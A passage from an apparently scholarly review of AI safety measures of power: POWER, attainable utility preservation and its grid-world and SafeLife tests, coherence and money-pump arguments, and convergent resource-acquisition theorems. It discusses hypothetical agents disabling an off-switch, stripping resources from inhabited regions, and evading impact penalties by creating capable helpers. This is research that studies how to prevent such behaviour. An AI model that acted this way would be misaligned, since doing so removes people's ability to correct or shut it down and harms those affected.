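On AXRP, Turner said that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should help with the goal that people care about. He wrote the POWER paper partly to find one. A short derivation shows that the two measures are closely related.

If rewards depend only on the state, an action and doing nothing earn the same reward on the current step, so that reward cancels:

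$$Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid a}\big[V^*_R(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid \varnothing}\big[V^*_R(s')\big]\Big)$$

Now average over reward functions in which each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$. For this case Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, writes POWER as $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(V^*_{\mathcal D}(s')-\mu\big)$. Rearranging gives $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s')=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{POWER}(s')+\mu$. The mean $\mu$ is the same for every state, so it cancels too:

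$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big]=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid a}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid \varnothing}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big]\Big)$$

Without the absolute value, the average change in attainable utility is the change in POWER times a constant. The constant is 8.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 98 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is one reason the penalty needs scaling.

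The absolute value breaks the equality. The average size of a set of changes is at least as large as the size of their average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\big|Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big|\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid a}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid \varnothing}\big[\text{POWER}(s')\big]\Big|$$

The two sides are equal only if no goal gains while another loses. Compared with waiting, the cleaning robot's move from the hall to the kitchen changes $Q^*$ by −0.9 for the hall goal, +0.9 for the kitchen goal and −0.81 for each of the other two. The average change is −0.405, which is 8.1 times the fall in POWER from 1 to 0.95. (The robot's four goals aren't independent draws, but the cancellation only requires every state to have the same mean reward, which they do.) The average absolute change is 0.855, more than twice the size of the average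 change.

A penalty on attainable utility therefore discourages large changes in POWER in either direction, but it also discourages specialising. Entering the kitchen and entering the study both leave the robot with POWER 0.95. However, attainable utility for the kitchen goal is 1.71 higher after entering the kitchen, and attainable utility for the study goal is 1.71 higher after entering the study. Only a measure that keeps the goals separate can show these differences.

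### Tests in small grids

The *Conservative Agency* experiments used five small grid environments, each designed to encourage one kind of bad behaviour. In the first, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck. In the second, the shortest path runs into a pacing person. The third has an off-switch, and the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch within two steps, so it should leave the switch alone and fail to reach the goal. In the fourth, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it should not then put the vase back to be destroyed. In the fifth, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone.

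Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers' score also subtracted 2 for the side effect, but this deduction was not part of the agent's reward. They used 30 auxiliary rewards, drawn at random for each trial, with $\gamma=0.996$ and $\lambda=0.67$. The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The researchers compared it with versions that each lacked one feature, and with *relative reachability*, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

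| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP | none |
| Ordinary learner with no penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP without a model to plan with | off-switch |
| AUP penalising losses only | off-switch |
| AUP comparing with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP comparing with never having acted | vase on belt |
| Relative reachability | off-switch, vase on belt |

These results are clean, but the team chose the environments to bring out exactly these failures. The failure without a planning model shows how easily the penalty can miss a delayed effect. $Q^*$ for doing nothing assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, and an agent with the goal of staying on would disable the switch one step later. In the paper's example, the penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1. If the comparison is with doing nothing until shutdown, the penalty is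 $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's discount factor.

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for choosing attainable utility over reachability. A stronger argument for attainable utility is that it takes less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP needs one value function per auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough in the crate environment.

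### Compared with what?

Three rows of the table differ only in the *baseline*, the alternative with which the agent compares its action. Comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent for any change since the beginning, including changes it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to prevent all change, which is why it blocked the pallet. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In that world the vase has fallen off the belt, so the agent receives a penalty on every step that the rescued vase survives. It therefore collected its reward and put the vase back. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave a grimmer version, in which a machine cures cancer and then kills as many people as the disease would have killed.

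Full AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares acting now with not acting now, given everything that has already happened. The rescued vase then becomes part of the status quo. Krakovna and colleagues found a case where this goes wrong. A robot opens a door on its way out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and wreck the room. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the wreckage. Closing the door would prevent it, which changes the robot's attainable utilities, so the robot is penalized for closing the door but not for leaving it open. If the robot planned ahead, it would also be penalized for opening the door, but it would still be penalized for closing it.

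When asked about this, Turner conceded that the baseline does not distinguish changes caused by wind from changes caused by people. He had wanted it to include people's reactions so that an agent would not resist when people corrected it, but he knew of no clean way to separate those reactions from the effects of weather.

The baseline also assumes that doing nothing is possible and safe, but for a car in the fast lane it is neither. Turner suggested that a good default would keep the agent able to pursue whatever goal people might give it later, and that in small, closed environments the default could be to maximise power. Filan pointed out that in the real world this would mean accumulating resources, and wondered whether merely maintaining power would be better. Turner found that plausible, but thought that either default would fail on the conveyor belt, where the agent is supposed to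 let the object fall. These defaults also make AUP circular, because it was meant to limit changes in an agent's power but would now need a measure of power before the comparison could start.

### SafeLife

Results from grids with a few dozen states are weak evidence about larger environments. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, from Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they named AUP among the methods that needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. The following year, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli worked on applying AUP to such environments.

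In SafeLife, the agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but the reward doesn't penalise it for disturbing the green patterns it meets. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

The game has billions of states, so assigning a random reward to each was infeasible. The team instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning $Q$-values for this reward and a further 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the tasks needed longer or staged training. The comparison below is with the same learning algorithm, PPO,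 trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with cells spawning at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder method, which penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from its initial state, did as well as AUP or better on side effects in the three tasks with static surroundings, though it usually earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward, so that task is the strongest evidence for AUP. The "remove red cells" result is weak, and the 28% figure probably overstates AUP's advantage, since a separate set of runs on the same task with the same settings gave just over half of PPO's side effects. The outcome also seemed to depend on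 which environments the random generator produced.

Surprisingly, the method worked with a single, nearly arbitrary auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal values for different goals are strongly correlated, so that wrecking a pattern lowers most of them together. This fits the link to POWER, because when most goals gain or lose together, the change in any one goal's value is a fair estimate of the average change. More auxiliary goals should then have given a steadier signal, but the method did worse with four or eight. They had no explanation for this. The agent may have learned some of those value functions badly, which would have made the penalty partly noise. Raising the penalty's final weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

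### Later work

Turner's thesis recasts the problem as a game in which the machine starts work before a person tells it its real objective. The machine does best by keeping its expected performance high across all the objectives it might receive. This gives a reason to preserve attainable utility, and it means the choice of auxiliary goals should depend on what people might plausibly ask for.

Nobody has an exact $Q^*$ for any goal when the agent is built on a language model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on the side effects of such agents has mostly been about evaluation, for example by letting them act on simulated tools. Other systems block actions that are hard to reverse. The most direct descendant of AUP is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). Their method keeps the sum of absolute differences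 from a cautious baseline but replaces the auxiliary $Q$-values with scores from weaker AI overseers, so the penalty no longer measures what the agent could attain. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during use, raising it after harmful actions, because the original method offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

### Whose ability, and which agent's?

The AUP penalty tracks what the *agent* could do, but a broken vase matters because of what its owner can no longer do. When Filan raised this with Turner, he replied that an agent's options are much easier to write down than a person's. People can lose only so much if they can still correct the agent and the agent can still do the right thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise contrasts its own method, which constrains harm to the recipient of care, with AUP, which protects the agent's own options.

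Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has raised a related concern that an agent could build or enlist a helper whose capability the measure doesn't count. If the agent's own attainable utilities stay about the same, the penalty stays small however capable the helper becomes. Creating a powerful helper may often change what the agent could attain, and so raise the penalty, but this depends on the auxiliary goals and on the helper, which could act to keep the agent's attainable utilities steady. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because the formula has no term for the helper's abilities.

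By the time of the podcast, Turner had become less enthusiastic about such penalties, though he still thought they could help stop robots from breaking things. He expected competition to undermine them for much more capable systems, because if $\lambda$ controls how much impact a machine may have, each firm has a reason to allow slightly more than its rivals, and the safeguard fails if even one firm allows too much.

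## Resource holdings in arguments from non-exploitability

Calculating POWER requires a distribution of goals, and calculating attainable utility requires at least one goal. Resource holdings, such as a bank balance, can be measured without specifying any goal, so they are by far the easiest of the three measures to observe. It is harder to explain why an agent with unknown goals should care about its holdings. The usual explanation starts from the idea of wasted resources.

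Suppose an agent with a pepperoni pizza will pay $1 to swap it for mushroom, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades it has the pizza it started with and $3 less. Anyone who keeps making these offers can take all its money. Economists and philosophers call this a *money pump*. An agent is *non-exploitable* if it never acts in a way that loses some of a resource and gains nothing in return.

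John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out that the example relies on two properties of money. Payments add up, so three payments of $1 make a loss of $3. More money is also better, other things equal, so having the same pizza and $3 less is worse. He calls anything with both properties a *measuring stick of utility*, because lengths along a straight line also add up, and a bigger number means a longer line.

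The measuring stick answers the common complaint that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. For example, an agent that swaps pizzas may just enjoy swapping them. Wentworth accepts that this agent could have a utility function over its history of swaps, but if more money is better for it, it can't have one over toppings alone. This claim is narrower than "the agent is irrational", and observing the agent's trades can refute it.

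### From trades to a utility function

Avoiding money pumps turns out to be equivalent to having a certain kind of utility function. Let $c(x,y)$ be the payment the agent accepts for moving from topping $x$ to topping $y$, which is negative if the agent receives money. Suppose no round trip of accepted trades costs the agent money, so the payments around any loop add up to zero or less. Now define $u(y)$ as the largest total payment along any path of accepted trades that ends at $y$:

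$$u(y)=\max_{x_0\to x_1\to\dots\to x_k=y}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}c(x_{i-1},x_i)$$

The empty path, on which the agent already has $y$ and pays nothing, has a total of 0. If there were a money pump, this maximum wouldn't exist, because the agent could always raise the total by going round the loop again. Without a money pump, cutting a loop out of a path never lowers the total, so it is enough to check the finitely many paths that visit each topping at most once.

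Take any accepted trade from $x$ to $y$ at price $c$, and add it to the end of the best path to $x$. The result is a path to $y$ with total $u(x)+c$. Since $u(y)$ is the largest total of any path to $y$,

$$u(y)-u(x)\;\ge\;c$$

An accepted trade takes $c$ from the agent's money and adds at least $c$ to $u$, so it never lowers $u$ plus money. Conversely, if some $u$ rises by at least the payment in every accepted trade, the payments around a loop can't add up to more than zero, because the changes in $u$ around the loop add up to zero.

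Here is an agent with no money pump. A minus sign means that it must receive at least that amount.

| Trade | Most it will pay | Change in $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni to mushroom | $1.00 | +1 |
| Mushroom to anchovy | $2.00 | +2 |
| Pepperoni to anchovy | $2.50 | +3 |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | −$1.50 | −1 |
| Anchovy to mushroom | −$2.50 | −2 |
| Anchovy to pepperoni | −$4.00 | −3 |

Every round trip leaves this agent between $0.50 and $1.50 richer. No sequence of swaps ending in pepperoni has a positive total cost, so $u$ is 0 for pepperoni. It is 1 for mushroom. It is 3 for anchovy, because the path through mushroom costs $3 and the direct swap only $2.50. If the agent starts with pepperoni and $10, its $u$ plus money is 10. Going to anchovy through mushroom leaves it with $7, so the sum stays at 10. Going directly leaves it with $7.50, so the sum rises to 10.5.

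If the agent would accept $2 instead of $4 to trade anchovy back for pepperoni, the loop through all three toppings costs it $1 + $2 − $2 = $1. No suitable $u$ then exists, because $u$ would have to give pepperoni a value at least 1 higher than pepperoni's own value.

The function is not unique. The agent pays $1 to move from pepperoni to mushroom but wants $1.50 to move back, so mushroom could be worth anything from $1 to $1.50 more than pepperoni. The derivation also assumes that the agent's prices don't depend on how much money it has left, but many sensible people would pay more for anchovy after a pay rise. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) gives an example of choices that fit an ordinary utility function but not one of the form $u$ plus money.

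Economists have known the underlying condition for decades as *cyclical monotonicity*. Castillo and Freer prove a version of the result with a similar construction that uses shortest paths through a network. They also tested the condition on 65 students, who chose between contracts for typing in census pages. For 77% of the students, the choices fitted some utility function well enough to rule out random choice, and for 86% of those students, the choices also fitted the form $u$ plus money. So people often meet the condition, at least for small stakes.

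The amount an agent can lose to money pumps measures how close it is to maximising a certain kind of utility function. Suppose a shopper buys one coffee and two teas on a day when coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and two coffees and one tea on a day when the prices are reversed. She spends $5 each day. If she had swapped the two purchases, she would have had the same drinks for $4 a day, so a trader who knew her habits could make $2 from her. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, prove that the amount a trader can extract in this way equals the smallest amount of utility the shopper could be wasting, over all well-behaved utility functions of the form $u$ plus money.

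That conclusion is stronger than the one about pizzas because it draws on more informative data. A shopper facing posted prices picks one basket from all those she could afford, so each purchase is evidence about every basket she passed over. The pizza derivation uses the trades that the agent accepts but ignores the ones that the agent refuses.

### Refusing every trade

An agent that refuses every trade cannot be exploited, but it also never accumulates resources. It passes the pizza test because it never pays for a trade, so it cannot lose money in a loop, and $u$ is 0 for every topping. If it starts with pepperoni and $10, it will have pepperoni and $10 forever. It would turn down anchovy for a cent, or a gift of a million dollars.

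Avoiding waste is therefore a weaker condition than taking every gain, which is in turn weaker than building up a stock of resources. The agent in the table accepts good offers and ends up with an anchovy pizza and less money than it began with. If more toppings were on sale, it might sensibly spend its last dollar. The derivation sets a lower bound on $u$ plus money, but not on money alone, which is what resource holdings measure.

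*Let's look for coherence theorems* shows that a richer setting doesn't always force even a cautious agent to maximise expected utility. In its example, a player can pass or name a whole number. If her number matches a hidden one, she loses something, and otherwise she wins something. No other strategy does at least as well as passing in every case, because any number she names could be the hidden one. Yet passing doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities and values she might have. There are infinitely many numbers, so some of them must be extremely unlikely to be the hidden one. Even if the loss is a million times as bad as the prize is good, she does better on average by naming a number whose chance of matching is below one in two million. The example depends on there being infinitely many numbers, and the post leaves open whether the same thing can happen in games of limited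 length.

An agent that never moves does worse in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024), which uses no money. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps and cares only about the state it ends in. In an example with three rooms, the agent can move from any room to any other at every step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it could have ended in the study, so if the policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the study. If it starts in the study, the same reasoning shows that the study must be at least as good as the kitchen. The policy is therefore optimal only if all the rooms are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

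Rewards must be restricted to final states, because if they could also arrive along the way, one could justify any policy by rewarding whatever it does at each step. The toy theorem, like the shopper's purchases, takes into account what the agent turned down, so staying put fails here even though it passes the pizza test. But the theorem doesn't involve a stock of anything, and a policy of walking to the study and staying there passes.

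### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Arguments from non-exploitability usually conclude that a sufficiently capable AI must act as if it maximised expected utility, since otherwise it would follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people cite for this conclusion and argued that none of them proves it.

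Thornley mainly disputes *completeness*, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If you are exactly indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one makes you prefer it, as when someone adds a cent to one of two identical banknotes. But someone torn between a job as a nurse and a job as a carpenter may still be torn after the hospital adds $100 to its offer. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*.

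A gap could expose the person to a money pump. Because she has no preference between nursing and carpentry, she might trade the nursing job with the extra $100 for the carpentry job, and then trade the carpentry job for the nursing job without the $100, losing $100 for nothing. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing something she likes less than an option she already turned down. This rule prevents the second trade without requiring her to act against any preference, because she had none between carpentry and plain nursing. If she knows which offers are coming and can plan for them, nobody can pump her, although no utility function describes her preferences. The pizza derivation doesn't cover her, since her trades depend on what she turned down earlier as well as on what she now has.

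Wentworth replies that his standard is *Pareto efficiency* and that exploitation was never the central issue. A strategy is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative does better in some respect that the agent cares about and at least as well in all the others. An agent that loses money to a trader falls short of this standard, but so does a bacterium that wastes energy as heat, even though nobody profits from the waste.

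Wentworth once thought that an agent with incomplete preferences could be non-exploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that it generally can't, because it would do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences. They picture such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto swapping it for another. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

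Suppose half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises John's average value from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

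The agreement may need some randomness. If the offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes three times as often as the other offer, always accepting both would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if David and John accept the pepperoni offer only one time in three and always accept the other, they have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average then rises to 2.75, and John gains too.

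Thornley answered that an agent able to look ahead can get these gains without filling in its preferences. It only has to reject a plan when John and David both prefer the same available alternative, and it can leave the remaining plans unranked. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A far-sighted designer or a training process could still shape a short-sighted agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case, which is realistic, but it doesn't show that any capable agent will complete its own preferences. They also present their argument as a sketch and list several gaps, such as what happens when John and David expect different offers.

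Thornley has the stronger argument about what anyone has proved. But the dispute matters less for resource holdings than one might expect, because an agent with complete and perfectly efficient preferences can still prefer to spend everything today.

### Is the resource an extra assumption?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different step. If an AI may have preferences about anything, including the entire history of the universe, then consistency rules out no behaviour, so knowing only that an AI is intelligent, and therefore coherent, doesn't tell you what it will do. Predicting its behaviour requires a further assumption, such as that there is some resource the AI doesn't care about for its own sake but can spend on things it does care about. Shah thought that many arguments for AI risk implicitly relied on this assumption without defending it. Turner takes the same view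 of preferences over whole histories in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, which also extends his results on power-seeking from utility functions to coherent preference orderings.

Wentworth replied that limited resources are everywhere. Even an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food has to economize on energy and scarce molecules, so the theorems yield predictions about it that a biologist could test and might find false. Shah agreed that the right assumption will often be obvious for a particular system, and that the theorems then have real content. He still rejected the abstract argument from intelligence straight to danger. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed about little.

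Shah's point matters more for measuring power than for studying bacteria, because anyone who measures an AI's power by its holdings has to decide which resources to count. Coherence alone doesn't determine the answer. The assumption that more of a resource is better can also fail for ordinary reasons. If developers train a system to use as little computing time as possible, it then has preferences about computing time for its own sake, and more isn't better for that system.

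In the comments on the toy theorem, Wentworth gave another reason to expect AI systems to be efficient with the resources people care about. People will train them to be, because resource use is easy to measure. He added that he had moved away from this framing and now prefers to talk about goals that are distant in time or space. The argument about training seems sound, but a system that does its work with less computing time doesn't need to hold more of it, so training for efficiency may well work against accumulation.

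### When it pays to acquire

An efficient agent still needs a reason to get more of a resource. It has one if another unit can help it achieve its goal, there is enough time to benefit from that unit, and the benefit exceeds what the agent gives up to get it.

Suppose a solar panel takes 10 units of energy to build and produces 1 unit a day from the next day on. An agent whose work ends in five days would be 5 units worse off for building it, while one with a hundred days left would be 90 units better off. If an agent has no deadline but discounts energy by a factor of $\gamma$ per day, the panel's output is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ units. This is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 19 at $\gamma=0.95$, so only the more patient agent would build the panel. An agent with no further use for energy won't build it however patient it is, because the output is worth nothing to it.

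*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a theorem. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is a sum of one term per region. The agent knows exactly what every action will do and picks the plan with the highest utility.

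Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The model can therefore describe an agent that does not care what happens in a region but can still use the resources there. An agent can also leave resources unused without penalty, which economists call *free disposal*, so having more resources never makes it worse off.

The key definition is that of a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses at every step and produces something new in at least one step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which generate as much energy as it took to make them. Their definition is stricter than the example suggests, because a panel that takes months to generate that much energy would qualify only if a single step of the model covered those months.

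Let $W_0$ be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from region $i$. Let $W_1$ be what it can get from them with the help of a cheap lunch in $i$, where the lunch uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves free. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference that the state of region $i$ itself can make to the agent's utility. The most general version of the theorem is that if

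$$W_1 > W_0+\Delta_i$$

then every optimal plan includes at least one action in region $i$ that produces new resources.

The proof compares two kinds of plan. A plan that produces nothing new in region $i$ gets at most $W_0$ plus the value of the best state of $i$. A plan that includes the cheap lunch gets at least $W_1$ plus the value of the worst state of $i$. The second amount is larger when $W_1 - W_0$ exceeds $\Delta_i$, the difference in value between those two states. If $W_0$ is 5 and $W_1$ is 9, for example, the agent is sure to take something from the region when $\Delta_i$ is less than 4, and the theorem doesn't apply when $\Delta_i$ is 4 or more. When the agent is indifferent to the region, $\Delta_i$ is 0 and any gain elsewhere is enough.

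The theorem's conclusion, "at least one action", is modest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but an agent that picked a single apple and left would satisfy the theorem. That falls far short of the degree of pursuit that Thorstad says an argument for catastrophe needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he also finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising, giving the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning.

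### A goal that is soon satisfied

In the *Bit Universe*, a worked example in the same paper, the agent comes much closer to seizing all resources. Each region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

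Suppose each region has 10 bits and the agent is indifferent to one region, where people live. If the other regions contain at least 10 zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the inhabited region, or all but one. Each burned bit lets the agent turn a 0 into a 1 in a region it cares about, and there are enough zeros to use all 10 bits.

Now suppose the other regions contain only three zeros and are otherwise full of 1s. The agent burns three bits in the inhabited region to flip the three zeros, and then has everything it wants. The other seven bits are of no use to it. The model allows the agent to burn them, since this would not hinder its goal, but the agent will leave them alone if burning a bit has even a slight disadvantage for it. The laws of this universe and the agent's indifference to people are the same in both cases, but here the agent achieves its goal before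 it runs out of bits to burn.

One could object that a real agent is never certain it has finished, as Bostrom's paperclip maker illustrates by continuing to check its 32 paperclips. The Bit Universe leaves out this uncertainty because its agent knows everything. Suppose instead that each flip fails one time in ten without the agent being able to tell, and that each further unit of energy spent on a bit gives another independent chance of success. A second attempt adds 0.09 to the chance that the bit is a 1, a third adds 0.009, and a fourth adds 0.0009. If spending a unit of energy reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, it makes three attempts on each bit and stops, having burned nine bits instead of three. Without that loss of utility, it would have burned the tenth bit too. Uncertainty can therefore greatly increase how much energy an agent uses, but any fixed loss of utility per unit eventually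 stops it.

An upper bound on the agent's utility function, one of several remedies Thorstad mentions, is not enough by itself to protect the inhabited region. The Bit Universe has finitely many bits, so the agent's utility already has a maximum, yet the agent still strips the region in the case with plenty of zeros. The region is protected when getting another unit of energy stops being worthwhile for the agent while there is still some left.

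The physicist Frank Tipler argues that resources are so plentiful in space that powerful machines would have no reason to compete with people for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent that can mine the asteroids may still want the Earth, and that to show it won't, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day. They are right about goals that always have a use for more resources. But if the asteroids are enough to satisfy the goal, $W_1$ equals $W_0$ and their theorem doesn't show that the agent has any reason to touch the Earth. Tipler's conclusion therefore holds for some goals, but the abundance of resources can't establish it for all of them.

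An agent that gives the inhabited region some weight doesn't necessarily protect it either. It turns bits there into 1s and burns nearly all the rest, leaving at most one 0. So people who wanted the region left as it was don't get that, whether or not the agent cares about it. Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights, and that a large enough weight would make resources flow into the inhabited region from elsewhere. That is true of the model, but it helps people only if they also want the region full of 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that anyone could write down human preferences so neatly, but this is a separate claim that their theorems don't support.

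### What counts as a resource?

The rules of the Bit Universe specify that energy is the resource. Wentworth's *measuring stick problem* is how to identify resources when nobody has labelled them. For example, what program could you run on a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics to find whatever functions as money? Watching how agents trade won't solve the problem, because you can only interpret a trade as a payment if you already know which side of it is the money.

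Wentworth proposes looking at how influence travels. An agent can control many things nearby, but only a few of them affect anything far away or much later. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, move and destroy units and buildings all over the map. Most of those details stop mattering over a long game, but the amount of each resource a player has continues to matter. Agents that want to control distant outcomes will therefore compete for the same few variables. Wentworth stresses that this limit on distant influence is a feature of the world that can be described without mentioning agents, and Turner quotes the proposal with approval.

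The idea is promising, but it doesn't yet identify what a measure of resource holdings should count. The position of a set of railway points is a nearby variable that determines where a train ends up hours later, and people might well fight over the lever. But an agent can't have more or less of a position, and two positions can't be added together. A password is similar. Variables like these give an agent control over distant outcomes but have neither of the properties that made money useful as a measure. Wentworth seems willing to move away from money, since he suggests that the ultimate resource may be the set of actions open to the agent. That set is much closer to what POWER measures than to a bank balance.

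Even ordinary resources are useful only in some environments. Turner remarks that "money is useless when alone in Alpha Centauri", whereas remaining lifetime is still useful. Dollars are useful on Earth because people accept them in exchange for nearly anything. An extra year of fuel would let a probe alone near another star do more, but doubling or emptying its bank account on Earth would not affect what it could do.

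## Where the three measures agree and where they disagree

We can compare the probe's fuel with its bank balance without a distribution of goals or a set of prices, because the comparison concerns only what the probe can do. Oberman defines this kind of comparison formally. The *feasible set* of a state is all the futures an agent can bring about from that state by choosing different policies. One state is at least as powerful as another if its feasible set contains the other's. This ranking, called the *dominance order*, leaves many pairs of states unranked. When it does rank a pair, neither average optimal value nor attainable utility can rank the two states in the opposite order.

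### Containment and every possible goal

The value of a future is the sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by the discounted time the agent spends there. Containment therefore turns out to mean the same as being at least as good for every goal:

$$\mathcal F(x)\supseteq\mathcal F(y)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V^*_R(x)\ge V^*_R(y)\ \text{ for every reward function } R$$

If the feasible set of $x$ contains that of $y$, an agent at $x$ can bring about whatever future is best from $y$, so it does at least as well for every goal. Conversely, if an agent does at least as well from $x$ as from $y$ for every goal, the feasible set of $x$ contains that of $y$. Suppose instead that some future is feasible from $y$ but not from $x$. An agent can mix two plans by tossing a coin, so feasible sets have no dents or holes, and a flat surface can separate the missing future from everything feasible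 from $x$. The slope of that surface gives one number for each state. Using those numbers as rewards gives a goal for which the missing future beats everything feasible from $x$, which contradicts the assumption. Tarsney uses the same step for his sets of probability distributions over outcomes.

The equivalence depends on allowing the agent to choose at random. Suppose one café lets you choose between tea and coffee, and another has a machine that dispenses one or the other with equal probability. The first café is at least as good whatever you like to drink. But its feasible set contains the machine's 50/50 future only if you may choose at random.

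Attainable utility is the highest value that one goal gives to anything in the feasible set, and average optimal value averages this maximum over goals. Neither can fall when the set grows. Oberman concludes that all measures with this property agree on the pairs that the dominance order ranks and disagree only on the others. Agreement here includes ties, since a larger set may leave a particular goal no more attainable than before. Resource holdings, such as a bank balance, are not a function of the feasible set, so connecting them to it takes a separate argument.

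### Removing the starting state

Oberman's definition counts the time an agent spends in its starting state, so if it is taken literally, the dominance order never ranks two different states. For any two states $x$ and $y$, one possible goal is to spend as little time as possible in $x$. An agent that starts in $x$ has already spent a step there. An agent that starts in $y$ can't be in $x$ until at least one step later, and if it ever gets there, it can copy the other agent's best plan from then on. The agent that starts in $y$ therefore does strictly better at this goal, so $x$ doesn't dominate $y$. The same argument with the states swapped shows that $y$ doesn't dominate $x$. Oberman's theorem is unaffected, because it compares a person in a single state at different levels of reliance on an AI adviser.

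One remedy is to start counting at the next step, as POWER does. For the cleaning robot at $\gamma=0.9$, this gives the following attainable utilities:

| Robot is in | Goal: hall | Goal: kitchen | Goal: study | Goal: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Kitchen | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Study | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

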